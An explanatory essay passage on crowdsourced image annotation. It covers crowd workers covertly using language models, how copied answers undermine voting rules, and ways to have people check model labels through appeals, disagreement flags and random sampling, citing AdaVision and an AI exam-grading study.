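Hiring people doesn't guarantee that they will write the answers themselves. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text.

That was a single text task, of a kind language models were already good at. Describing a saliency map was much harder to hand over at the time because few workers had a tool that accepted pictures, but now they have one. Workers are probably most likely to use a model for tasks that ask them to type names and reasons. Clicking "yes" is so quick that pasting the picture into a chatbot may not be worth the effort, though a worker could automate that too.

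A voting rule treats each worker's answer as separate evidence. If three workers copied their answers from the same model, the developer has paid three times for one opinion. The program stops because the answers all agree, even when the model is wrong. A developer might not mind the copying if it only made the answers better.

It also means accuracy figures from older studies may no longer apply. SECA's crowd experiment dates from 2021 and Scalpel-HS's from 2022. A developer who repeated them today might get more fluent but less varied descriptions, and could not tell from the text alone whether the workers had looked at the maps.

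### Having people check the model

If some answers will come from a model anyway, the developer may prefer to use one openly and pay people to check it. In AdaVision, for example, the user marks a small number of pictures and a program sorts the rest. In a study, people found more failures with AdaVision than with a plain search, and they rated its difficulty lower, at 3.05 out of 5 against 4.10. But the study tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed in the pictures that users skipped.

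People can instead look only at disputed answers. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an example from outside computer vision, an AI system that examined 247 students in 546 sittings and graded them without a person reviewing the grades first. Students could appeal to a teaching assistant, who read the transcript and the code. The paper reports 23 appeals over 461 graded results, or about 5%. An assistant spent about 40 hours over the semester running the system, plus two to three hours per exercise reviewing the topics. Human examiners would have spent about 146 hours on the sittings alone.

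Thirteen of the 23 appeals came from one recurring error, which the staff then corrected for every affected student. A developer could do the same. If a checker finds that an annotator has called a shark's fin a wave, it makes sense to fix that answer and look for the same mistake in the other pictures.

The low number of appeals is weaker evidence that the grades were right, because students have no reason to contest a grade that is too high. When the task is labeling pictures, no one appeals a wrong answer, so a diagnostic program would have to find doubtful answers itself, for example by asking two models the same question and sending a person the answers that differ. This would catch random errors but miss errors that both models make.

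A random sample can catch those too. If a person checks 200 of the model's answers and finds no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all the answers are wrong. But errors can be rare overall and still cluster in the pictures that matter, so the checker should concentrate on the answers where a mistake would hide a fault. In the kitchen example, these are the pictures labelled "kitchen" in which the annotator found no oven. Checking only those would recover all 20 missed ovens without anyone having to look at the 80 pictures in which the annotator found one.
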